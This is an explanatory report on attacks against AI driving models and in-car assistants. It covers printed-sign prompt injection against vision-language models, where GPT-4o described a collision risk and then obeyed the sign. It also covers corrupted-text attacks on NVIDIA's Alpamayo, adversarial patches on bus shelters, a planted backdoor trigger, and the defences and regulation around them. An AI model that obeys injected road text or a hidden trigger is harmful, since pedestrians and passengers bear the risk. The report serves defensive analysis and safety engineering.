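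The study's closed-loop test used a simulated drone that had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs. Without a sign, it always chose the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, even though the drone's height and angle and the lighting kept changing. This is good evidence that a sign can keep its influence as the camera moves. But the drone was choosing a roof from the air, whereas a car would have to keep making the wrong decision as a pedestrian got closer and filled more of the picture.

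Neither model was built to drive. A carmaker's model learns from many recordings of human drivers, who obey road signs and ignore advertising. It might have learned to do the same, or it might have learned to follow any text that looks official, and an attack on GPT-4o doesn't show which.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones differ a lot in how they treat text in images. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that hostile text in an image was about a fifth as effective against GPT-4o as hostile text sent as ordinary text. It found little difference for Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

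Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models as agents carrying out a user's request while an image contained a competing instruction. GPT-5 could read the text very well but usually left it out of its plans. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed such text more often, including when it was harmful. The main tests covered image editing and household tasks. The basic version used plain text and didn't search for the most effective design, so GPT-5 might do worse against a sign made specifically for it.

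Chang and colleagues also criticise CHAI for asking the model an open question about what the vehicle should do. The model had no conflicting instruction, so it could follow the sign more easily. The criticism is fair for signs that order a turn, because a robotaxi has a route and would have to leave it to obey the sign. It is weaker for a crossing full of people, where the car should stop without a passenger asking.

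### Did the signs defeat redundant safety systems?

Some press reports claimed more than the experiments showed. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writes that a sign can trick AI into "pushing through those redundant safety measures" that normally stop a car when someone has covered up a stop sign. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* claims that printed words can override sensors and context.

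The vehicle tests had no redundant safety system for the attack to defeat. DriveLM worked from photographs, and the robot relied on one camera. Neither set-up had radar to detect obstacles or a safety checker that could block the model's decision. The model overrode its own stated concern about a collision, but that concern was not an independent check.

The model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 81.8% of cases, and the danger in some scenes was another vehicle. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* instead says that the driving system ignored pedestrians in 81.8% of cases. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* more carefully describes the danger as only simulated so far, but this gives slightly too little weight to the printed signs in the corridor.

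Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail that the attack would only matter for a car that relied entirely on one vision-language-action model. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told him that no production car yet let a vision-language model control its behaviour alone. Mobileye has an obvious interest in saying this, and it described its design without offering a test against such signs. Its argument is still sound, though limited. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on complete driving systems in a simulator and found that the parts around the model could affect whether an attack worked.

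Extra sensors help only if they can detect what is wrong. A radar can detect a car in the path, but not that a street is one-way. In Ismail's worst case, a person at a junction holds up a sign that sends robotaxis the wrong way down a one-way street. If the street is empty, every sensor will show a clear path.

A map would catch that error. Mobileye says its system also gives less weight to a new sign if other cars haven't followed it. This would help against a poster that human drivers ignore, but it would help much less in the first few minutes of real roadworks, when hardly any cars have passed the new sign.

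### Earlier attacks with readable text

Researchers knew before CHAI that visible words could mislead a model about what an image shows. They call these typographic attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which such text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

Later attacks chose the text more carefully. Cheng and colleagues placed words at random in an image, while Qraitem and colleagues had a model write the misleading text. SceneTAP had a model choose words and a position that would look natural in the scene, and it also worked with physical signs. All three wrote new text for each image and could not improve it after a failure. CHAI improved its text through a search for one sign that would work across many images.

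On the DriveLM photographs with GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded 56% of the time and CHAI 82%. In the drone landing, the rates were 6% and 73%, the basis for the researchers' claim of a tenfold improvement. But SceneTAP was designed to make a model describe a scene wrongly, and Burbano and colleagues had to adapt it to change a machine's actions. CHAI also had many attempts to get its sign right. The comparison therefore shows that repeated attempts help an attacker, but it is weaker evidence of which method is cleverer.

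*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) studied robots that obey harmful instructions written on a wall. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) deals with text that makes a robot's model think for too long. In a car, a two-second delay in reaching the right decision could be as dangerous as a wrong decision.

### The road worker's sign

Burbano and colleagues suggest several defences. A filter could remove text from the camera image or check the model's answer for signs of an injected command. Developers could train the model to ignore written commands. They could also try to adapt the mathematically proven defences against adversarial patches, which are computed patterns that confuse a model without using readable words. UC Santa Cruz says the group will also look at ways to authenticate text.

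Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) doubt that the simplest of these defenses would work on a public road. In their conference slides, they point out that a car has to read stop signs, that not all signs stay in one place, and that it is unclear how a car would determine which signs are legitimate. In their revised paper, they add that authentication requires a known, closed group of trusted people. A smart speaker can learn the voices of a household, but a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered, holding a sign that wasn't there the day before.

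Ignoring all text would therefore make the car more dangerous at roadworks. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving models under different countries' rules, a car in an American work zone must obey the flagger, the worker who directs traffic. In the British version, temporary rules override the normal road markings. Even without an attack, models often handle roadworks badly. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) identified eight recurring kinds of failure when vision-language models planned a path through them. Burbano and colleagues mention online videos of driverless cars that struggle to understand flaggers.

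The wording of a sign may not reveal whether it is genuine. Chang and colleagues show three pictures that contain the same instruction to turn right, so a filter that checks only the words must treat them alike. In the first picture, the instruction guides the car around a roadblock. In the second, it belongs to a parking sign unrelated to the car's route. In the third, an attacker is using it to send the car off a cliff.

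Chang and colleagues found that six existing defences also blocked too many useful signs, so they divided the work among three agents. One extracts the instructions from the image, a second decides whether the user's request or the sign should take priority, and a third makes the plan. With this arrangement, GPT-4o followed 99% of helpful instructions instead of 65%, and 0.7% of misleading ones instead of 8%. GPT-5 had already ignored all the misleading instructions in this test, but also nearly all the helpful ones. With the three agents, it followed 97% of the helpful ones and still none of the misleading ones.

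These results are encouraging, but most of the instructions were easier to judge than a road sign. A notice that a microwave is broken is obviously relevant to a robot about to use it, and an instruction to throw a credit card in the bin is obviously suspicious. A false detour sign, however, can look exactly like a real one. The deciding agent is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could design a sign to persuade it too.

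Burbano and colleagues conclude that the car has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its surroundings, physical state and task. A road worker can legitimately close a lane, send traffic onto the wrong side of the road or wave a car through a red light, but no instruction changes whether a pedestrian is in the way. One way to apply this would be to let text change which traffic rules apply, but use only sensors that don't interpret text to decide whether the path is clear.

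This rule would have stopped the car from driving into the crossing, whatever was printed on the sign. It would not stop a false detour sign from sending the car down an empty one-way street. To prevent that, the car could compare the sign with a map and a list of registered roadworks, and slow down or ask for help if they don't match. Emergency repairs would often be missing from the list, so the car would sometimes hesitate in front of a genuine road worker. An attacker could also exploit this check to stop the car, which is less serious than a collision but still dangerous on a fast road.

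## NVIDIA's Alpamayo and the safety checks around a driving model

Alpamayo is a more realistic target than the chatbots that followed printed signs, because NVIDIA built it for driving and several carmakers plan to use it. It makes mistakes even when no one is attacking it, so a carmaker also needs a safety checker that can reject an unsafe path.

### From camera images to a path

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design. Suppose the car comes up behind a slow van:

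1. The model receives recent images from several cameras and a record of the car's own movement. It can also receive text, such as a navigation instruction. Software converts all of this into tokens.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes a short explanation that links evidence in the images to a decision, for example that the car should slow down because the van is close.
3. The same model adds a rough path, also as tokens.
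4. A separate decoder turns the rough path into 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. Each point gives the car's position and the direction it should face.

The paper writes the whole sequence as

$$[o_{\text{image}},\ o_{\text{egomotion}},\ \text{Reason},\ \tau]$$

The two *o* terms are the images and the car's own movement, and τ is the path. Each part depends on everything to its left, so the path should follow from the reasoning.

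The decoder works with acceleration and curvature, which keeps the path within what a car can physically do, but such a path can still lead into a wall. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

NVIDIA trained the model on explanations that included a specific action and the evidence for it, because vague advice to be careful would not have determined what the car should do. Further training rewarded sound reasoning and paths that matched it. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that planned paths without reasoning, and had 25% fewer close encounters.

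The paper suggests that readable reasoning could also help with safety checks during a drive. If the road was clear according to the explanation but the radar detected a pedestrian, software could stop the car. This would work only if the car's path followed from the explanation.

NVIDIA has updated the Alpamayo family quickly. Alpamayo 1 had 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. NVIDIA (2026) announced version 1.5 that March, and by December the company was also promoting Alpamayo 2 Edge for industrial vehicles and robots.

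### Damaged text and unchanged images

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, May 2026) reports attacks on Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 that alter the text the model receives and leave the camera images alone. The attacker can't see the model's weights, and he can't add instructions, so the attack is data alteration rather than prompt injection. He can only damage the existing text with wrong capitals, scrambled words or stray characters, and a person could still read it.

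The researchers ran an open-loop test on 195 recorded scenes. The attacker could try up to 100 damaged versions of the text on each scene and needed only one to work. An attack on the path counted as a success if it added more than a metre of error. For attacks on the reasoning, a language model judged how far the meaning had changed.

The researchers also ran a closed-loop test on 50 clips in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, where the car followed the model's path and the next images changed to match. In this test, the software damaged the text at random before each decision and did not search for a version that worked. The researchers subtracted the error of a run with undamaged text, and counted the attack as successful if the car or its reasoning still strayed far enough from the reference for several steps in a row.

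| What the damaged text changed | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, open loop | 84% | 42% |
| Path, open loop | 34% | 12% |
| Reasoning, closed loop | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Path, closed loop | 72% | 48% |

The 89% reasoning figure in the paper's abstract is the open-loop result for one element of the explanation, the relation between the car and the object that matters.

Random damage changed the path more often in closed loop than a search did in open loop, possibly because errors can build up in closed loop. Chance may also have raised the closed-loop figure. Subtracting one undamaged run doesn't fully correct for chance, since two undamaged runs of the same clip can also follow different paths.

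Teymoorianfard and colleagues also measured whether the changed paths were more dangerous. In the open-loop test, they calculated how often the planned path would hit something, how often it came close, and the shortest time to a collision. When an attack on the path succeeded, the collision rate rose from about 10% to 16% for Alpamayo 1 and from zero to 11% for Alpamayo 1.5. The attack worked on only about 22 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5, so that increase amounts to two or three scenes.

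The closed-loop test measured collisions, driving in the wrong lane and leaving the road. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 caused three or four more collisions across the 50 clips, a far less alarming result than the 72% figure. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with undamaged text, and some attacks happened to make it do so less often.

Changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the path, which is the study's most useful finding for anyone designing a safety checker. Sometimes the explanation changed and the path didn't, but the path also sometimes moved a long way with nearly the same explanation. A checker needs to examine the path itself, because one that reads only the explanation would miss those large movements.

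### How realistic the text attack is

Teymoorianfard and colleagues justify the attack by noting that cars may get text from speech recognition, which makes errors. But the main tests damaged the model's default 29-token prompt, which a carmaker would normally store in its own software. Speech recognition also tends to produce wrong words rather than scrambled letters.

Alpamayo 1.5 accepts navigation commands, which are a more plausible entry point for an attack. Corrupting them changed the model's reasoning in 36% of open-loop scenes and its path in 12%, about the same as corrupting the main prompt.

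Undamaged malicious instructions had little effect on the open-loop results. The average path error was 0.93 metres with the neutral prompt and slightly lower, at 0.84 to 0.88 metres, with malicious ones. The prompt hardly varied in training, so the model's output may depend little on what the prompt means. If so, a malicious sentence could have little effect even though text unlike the training data still makes the model perform badly.

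The researchers also tested a simple defence, in which ordinary software cleaned up the text and matched each word to a small fixed vocabulary before the model received it. This cut the attacks' success rate against Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 84% to 43%. Attacks were also less effective on shorter text, changing the path in 15% of scenes with a 12-token prompt and in 53% with a 51-token one. A carmaker could go further and have the navigation software choose from a fixed list of commands, which would leave an attacker no free text to alter.

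The cleaner does nothing about the camera images, which anyone can influence from the roadside.

### Patches on a bus shelter

An adversarial patch is a computed pattern with no readable words, so a rule about which signs to trust doesn't help against it. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested patches on three camera-only research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator.

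The attacker controls an advertising panel and can query the model but not see inside it. In one scene, the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, with a patch of one square metre on a bus shelter. In the other, it drives at 85 km/h past a billboard, with a concrete barrier to its right. An attack counted as successful in a video frame if the model recommended the attacker's action, which was to drive on at the crossing or turn right towards the barrier. The search for each patch took about 6,000 queries.

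| Model | Unsafe advice at the crossing | Unsafe advice on the highway | Unsafe advice without a patch | Frames mentioning the pedestrian, without → with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 3.8% | 92.3% → 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 5.1% | 89.7% → 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 6.3% | 94.6% → 48.2% |

The patches made the models miss the pedestrian, whereas GPT-4o in the corridor had described the danger and then followed the sign. LeapVAD may have failed in both ways. It mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames and gave unsafe advice in 68%, so at least 16% of frames had both. But the researchers detected mentions by searching for words such as "pedestrian", so a statement that no pedestrian was present would also have counted.

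A common safeguard against brief errors is to act only when several frames agree. Fernandez and colleagues argue that this would fail here because the unsafe advice lasted for six to eight consecutive frames, or more than three seconds. The paper's count of 8 to 12 frames per run is a little puzzling. A car at 85 km/h covers the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, which gives about seven frames at the stated interval of half a second.

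The paper calls its tests closed-loop, but it measures advice frame by frame and gives no crash figures. In closed-loop driving, a single decision to brake would slow the car and change every later frame. The researchers did not print any patches, and they say trials with physical displays on a closed course should come next.

### The same patch on a different model

An attacker beside a road usually won't know which model a passing car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) therefore tested patches designed for one of the three models on the other two, in the same two scenes.

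The transfer rate is a patch's success rate on a new model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed for. For example, a patch that worked 80% of the time on its original model and 64% on another would have a transfer rate of 80%. The reported transfer rates were between 73% and 91%, and transferred patches produced the attacker's result in 65% to 79% of frames.

The researchers attribute much of this to the models' vision encoders, which turn images into tokens, because models with related encoders shared weaknesses more strongly. Encoders can't be the whole explanation, since OmniDrive has a different encoder from the others and was almost exactly as vulnerable to borrowed patches as Dolphins, with scores of 0.81 and 0.82.

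Adding a second driving model to check the first therefore helps less than one might expect if both rely on the same cameras. The result is also a reason for caution about open models, because anyone can download Alpamayo and practise attacks on it. A patch that works on Alpamayo might also work on the compressed versions that carmakers can put in their cars, though none of these studies tested that.

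An attacker who could alter the video itself wouldn't need a patch. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) digitally changed recorded driving videos in ways that are hard for a person to notice. They counted 46% to 84% of attacks as successful on one set of recordings, and Dolphins was the most resistant of the three models. But they judged success by how much the wording of the model's description changed, which is a poor guide to whether a car would crash. An attacker would also need access to the feed between the camera and the model.

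### Hidden triggers and a filter for images

In 2024, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a driving model during training. The model behaved normally until an everyday object such as a balloon appeared, then recommended a dangerous action. The attack, called BadVLMDriver, required access to the training process, which is much harder to get than a billboard. But a carmaker that adapts a downloaded model is trusting everyone who has handled it, and ordinary road tests would be unlikely to include the trigger.

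*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defends against patches and against faint noise spread over the whole image. A detector classifies each image as clean, patched or noisy. NutVLM then covers patches in grey and, for noisy images, adds text to the prompt that directs the model's attention back to the relevant parts of the scene.

The gains were small. The defence improved Dolphins' overall scores by 4.89%, and across the attacks tested, the average improvement was 3.83% for patches and 1.06% for noise. The detector had an F1 score of 74%, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both shares were 74%, it would miss about a quarter of attacks, and about a quarter of its alarms would be false. A false alarm could itself be dangerous, because the grey area might cover a real sign or a cyclist.

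### A component that can refuse the path

A safety checker only has to determine whether a strange path is safe to drive, regardless of whether a patch, a hidden trigger or an ordinary mistake caused it.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the classic design, called Simplex, in 2001. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the machine, while a simple controller that engineers can verify runs beside it. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. The Boeing 777 similarly used control laws from the older 747 as a backup for its new ones.

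With Simplex, a car stays safe even if an attacker completely manipulates the complex driving model, provided that the decision module has correct information and the simple controller still has a safe option. That option is usually to brake in the lane.

Simplex needs a definition of "safe". Mobileye proposed one in 2017 called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). It turns common-sense rules into calculations. A car must not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and must be careful where it can't see far. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The minimum distance to the vehicle ahead is:

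$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, ρ is its delay before braking, *a* is its maximum possible acceleration during that delay, and *b* is the minimum braking it can reliably achieve. The last term is the distance the vehicle ahead needs to stop from speed *v*<sub>f</sub> at its maximum braking *b*<sub>f</sub>. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

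### Fifteen metres from a pedestrian

For a stationary obstacle, and a car that doesn't accelerate during the delay, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 23 metres to stop. It travels 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 16.1 metres while slowing.

Suppose a patch has hidden a pedestrian from the driving model, and the model plans to drive straight on. The checker's radar detects someone 15 metres ahead. Since 15 is less than 23, the checker vetoes the path and brakes. The model's explanation, however persuasive, doesn't affect this decision because the checker doesn't read it.

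If the pedestrian stays where he is, the veto doesn't prevent the collision. The brakes act when the car is 8 metres away, and it hits him at about 35 km/h instead of 50. That halves the energy of the impact, which may well determine whether he survives. For the car to stop in time, the checker would have had to detect him at 23 metres. The checker therefore has to run all the time, and it can't prevent every collision with someone who suddenly steps into the road.

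At 30 km/h, the speed in the bus-shelter test, the same rule gives a stopping distance of about 10 metres. Fernandez and colleagues treat 10 metres from the crossing as the key decision point, so a checker that could detect the pedestrian would have had just enough room to stop the car.

Suppose a false detour sign causes the model to plan a turn into a closed road. The checker finds no vehicle, person or wall within the stopping distance, so it correctly applies its rule and approves the turn. If workers have dug a trench across the road, the outcome depends on whether the checker's sensors can detect holes as well as obstacles.

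### What the makers say about their own checkers

NVIDIA describes a design much like Simplex. It says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an AI system does the core driving alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", meaning software that engineers wrote in the traditional way. In another post, NVIDIA says this stack adds redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

TechDefused's *nvidia at ces autonomous driving full stack push and vera rubin* reports that NVIDIA spent five to seven years on this second system, and that a "policy and safety evaluator" decides which of the two is active at any moment. Constellation Research also lists the evaluator among the parts that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described. The evaluator corresponds to Sha's decision module. If it relied on the AI model's own confidence, an attacker who made the model confidently wrong would also defeat the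 evaluator. NVIDIA's account of the CLA doesn't explain how the evaluator decides or which sensors supply each system. It also doesn't name Alpamayo as the AI system, although press reports do.

NVIDIA offers Halos OS, a three-layer safety architecture for driverless vehicles. The bottom layer is an operating system certified to ASIL D, the strictest level in the car industry's main safety standard. The upper layers include emergency functions that NVIDIA calls guardrails for reasoning models. The certificate is good evidence that the operating system will run those functions reliably, but not that the functions will recognise every dangerous path.

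Waymo's safety report describes a separate collision-avoidance system that monitors the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system misses something. It also describes a second computer that can stop the car safely if the first one fails. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Mobileye's design for driverless cars has one system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, so a single patch is unlikely to mislead both.

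These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and none of the attack studies above tested a model together with its maker's safety checker. In the closed-loop test of Alpamayo, the simulated car followed the model's path unchecked, so the results show how often the checker would have needed to intervene, but not how often it would have failed to.

Better evidence may come from road trials. Einride, a Swedish company that operates self-driving trucks, will first run Alpamayo in "shadow mode", where the model plans but doesn't control the truck, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*. Einride can then compare the model's decisions with those of its existing software and its human driver. A road evaluation is due in the second half of 2027. NVIDIA has also introduced Halos SAFE, a framework that combines simulation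 and physical tests into safety evidence that others can trace. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* notes that none of NVIDIA's European projects was running as a full commercial service on public roads as of October 2026.

### Where a checker falls short

A checker that uses the same cameras as the model can make the same mistakes, as the transfer study suggests. Radar is much safer in this respect because it doesn't detect printed patterns. But it has trouble telling a stationary car from a bridge or a roadside barrier, which is why many older driver-assistance systems largely ignored stationary objects at high speed.

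A checker is also limited to the rules that someone wrote for it. The collision rules above don't cover a flooded underpass or a police cordon, for example. Engineers can add rules for such hazards, but the list has no obvious end. Carmakers became interested in language models because the models might cope with situations that nobody had written a rule for. The car depends most on the model in those situations, which are also where the checker helps least.

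The most awkward problem is needless braking. A checker that examines ten paths a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejected one path in 100,000, the car would brake needlessly about every three hours, which few drivers would tolerate. Engineers can make the checker less sensitive or have it wait for confirmation, but then it reacts later to real dangers.

Uber's test programme handled this trade-off badly. In March 2018, one of its self-driving Volvos killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. No attacker was involved, but the case shows how a company can weaken a safeguard because it is inconvenient.

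An attacker could cause false alarms. Peng and colleagues cite research on posters that resemble part of the road surface and make a car's software detect obstacles that aren't there. If a checker relies on the same detector, the poster will stop the car. If the car brakes from 50 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash, and many people drive closer than that.

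A checker can reduce this risk by braking gently when only one sensor reports an obstacle and hard when two agree, or by checking what is behind the car before braking. The attacker then has to deceive more than one sensor to cause an emergency stop. However, the car responds more slowly when one sensor fails and the other correctly detects a person.

In a level 2 car such as the CLA, the driver is another safety check. Drivers can ignore a false sign and steer out of a closed road, which no collision rule would do. They are least likely to be ready to intervene if the car has driven well for the past hour.

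### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It took effect in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its protections, and monitor for attacks after the cars are sold. It must report to the authorities at least once a year. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics didn't comply with the regulation.

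Most of the threats the regulation lists involve someone getting into the car's networks, software or data, which a patch on a bus shelter doesn't do. But the manufacturer also has to consider any other relevant risk, and leaving out attacks through the camera would be hard to justify now that researchers have published so many. The regulation doesn't set a maximum attack success rate. Two manufacturers might both get approval even if one tested its driving model against hundreds of patches and the other against very few.

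Separate UN rules cover the driving itself. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies to level 2 systems and requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention. Regulation 157 allows a car to drive itself within its lane on motorways under certain conditions. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving and sent it to the parent forum for a vote that June. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about half a year after adoption, so manufacturers would not have to comply before 2027.

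The draft requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system and to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities would audit the argument, test the vehicle, and receive reports on how it performs in service. This approach suits a driving model better than a fixed list of test manoeuvres, because an auditor could ask what happens when the model is wrong and request evidence that the checker catches the error. What the audit finds will depend on how much the auditor knows about attacks.

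ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It calls for engineers to set safety requirements for the AI component, control the quality of its training data, test it, argue from the evidence that it is safe enough, and keep monitoring it in use. It mainly covers errors and inadequate performance, while another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks. A patch falls between the two, since the attacker exploits a weakness in the model's performance without breaking into anything. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer's contract requires it. As a "publicly available specification", it is also provisional, and ISO must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

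The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can order a recall if it finds a defect. The CLA's driver assistance was due to reach American roads first, so the public evidence about its safety checker comes mostly from NVIDIA and Mercedes.

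## Voice assistants in the cabin and what they may control

The checks around a driving model examine the path a car is about to take, so they don't stop a voice assistant from switching off the headlights, which leaves the path unchanged. Carmakers now build these assistants on language models. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026), a study from BMW's research group and the Technical University of Munich, reports that BMW's assistant runs on an Amazon Alexa model, Volkswagen's on ChatGPT and Mercedes's on Google's Gemini. Assistants in production cars can already operate the climate control, windows and lighting. In April 2026, Google began replacing its older assistant with Gemini in cars that have its software built in, according to the announcement *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026).

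### Gemini in a Waymo robotaxi

The robotaxi company Waymo gave its assistant very little control. Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt* published more than 1,200 lines of instructions for the assistant, which she had found in the code of Waymo's phone app. Gülen's *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Waymo had been testing the assistant in its cars. A Waymo spokesperson said only that the team was always tinkering with features and some might not reach riders.

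The instructions distinguished the assistant from the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for its driving system. If a rider asked the car to go faster or turn, the model had to reply that it couldn't control the driving. It had to send riders to the app to change their destination. For an urgent stop, it had to direct them to a button on the car's screen, which asked for confirmation.

The prototype assistant had only 12 functions, which switched the cabin lights on and off, controlled music playback, read and set the temperature and fan speed, called rider support, and looked up the car's location. None changed the speed or route, or opened a window. A rider who jailbroke the assistant might have got it to agree to drive faster, but the car wouldn't have sped up. As with the view-only connections that banks offer to outside agents, leaving out a function is a much stronger limit than a written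 instruction. The software that receives the model's tool calls must still reject any function that isn't on the list.

Long instructions can also contradict themselves. Waymo told its model in one passage to guess what an unclear request meant and ask the rider to confirm, and in another not to guess but to offer the rider a choice. The contradiction hardly matters when a rider asks for music, but instructions like these are a poor basis for controlling anything dangerous.

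Waymo launched the Gemini assistant in beta in 2026 in the Ojai, its purpose-built robotaxi. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) says that Gemini operates independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. The one exception to this separation is that a rider can now ask Gemini to have the car pull over. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) omits this exception and describes Gemini as operating "entirely independently" of the Waymo Driver.

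The exception is reasonable, since a passenger who feels ill shouldn't have to search through a menu. The rider only requests the stop, so the driving system presumably still decides where it is safe to stop. But someone who manipulated Gemini might be able to stop the car somewhere the passenger doesn't want to be. The prototype's screen button asked for confirmation and let the rider cancel afterwards. Waymo's announcement mentions neither safeguard for voice requests.

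### A reading light on a dark highway

On 25 February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20, a Chinese electric car, asked it by voice to turn off the reading lights. The car turned off its headlights instead and hit a highway guardrail (Caixin, *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate*, 2026). The driver repeatedly asked the car to restore the lights, but the system replied that it couldn't complete the operation (CarNewsChina, 2026). The incident was a misunderstanding rather than an attack, and nobody was hurt.

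There is good evidence that this happened. The Drive links to dashcam footage of the crash, and Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* reports that Mu Jun, a senior sales executive at Lynk & Co, confirmed the incident and apologised the next day.

It's less clear what kind of software made the mistake. Caixin describes a voice recognition system, while CleanTechnica's *Cars Shouldn’t Control Critical Safety Systems With Chatbots* (2026) calls it a chatbot, so a language model may not have been involved. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, says the system mistook a request about all the reading lights for one about all the vehicle's lights. A language model could make the same error, and an attacker could try to cause it.

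If Waymo's prototype had misunderstood a rider in this way, the headlights would have stayed on, because its two lighting functions controlled only the cabin lights. CleanTechnica rightly asks why the Z20's assistant had access to the headlights at all.

### From a spoken word to a lamp

In a typical design, a command such as "turn off the reading light" would go through five steps:

1. A microphone records the command. Software transcribes it, or the model processes the sound directly.
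2. The model chooses a function and its values, for example "reading light" and "off", and sends them as a tool call.
3. Ordinary software compares the call with a list of permitted commands. It can also check the state of the car, such as its speed.
4. A gateway, which is a computer that connects the car's internal networks, forwards the message to the network that serves the lights or blocks it.
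5. An electronic control unit, a small computer that operates one part of the car, switches off the lamp.

An instruction to the model affects only the second step, so an attacker who manipulates the model can get past that instruction. The list and the gateway still apply whatever the model outputs.

The gateway matters most for steering and brakes. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) warns that forged messages on a car's internal networks can directly change braking or steering, and that an entertainment system can be a bridge to those networks. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used such a bridge to interfere with a Jeep Cherokee's brakes and transmission over the internet, through conventional hacking without a language model. A gateway that never forwards brake or steering messages from the entertainment side would stop a manipulated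 assistant from doing the same, as long as the attacker can't reprogram the gateway.

Separating the networks protects the headlights less if the carmaker wants drivers to control them by voice. A message to switch them off looks the same whether or not the driver asked for it, so the gateway needs a further rule, such as blocking the message while the car is moving. The gateway should get the speed from the car's sensors, because a manipulated assistant could report a false one.

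Some newer cars also run many functions on a few central computers, so there may be no separate network between the assistant and the headlights. Software permissions then have to block the commands that a gateway would otherwise block. Internet Info Agency says that the Z20 has this kind of centralised design and initially failed to isolate the permissions for safety-critical functions properly.

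### How well models judge a command

A carmaker could also ask the model to judge whether a command is safe. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 202 written scenarios. Each scenario specified the command, who gave it, whether the car had verified the speaker, what the car was doing, and which functions were available. The model could carry out the command, refuse it, ask what the speaker meant, require confirmation, leave the action to the driver's own controls, start an emergency response, or report that the function didn't exist.

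| Model | Correct decisions | Wrongly approved, of 161 | Wrongly refused, of 41 | Correctly left to manual control, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 2 | 13 |
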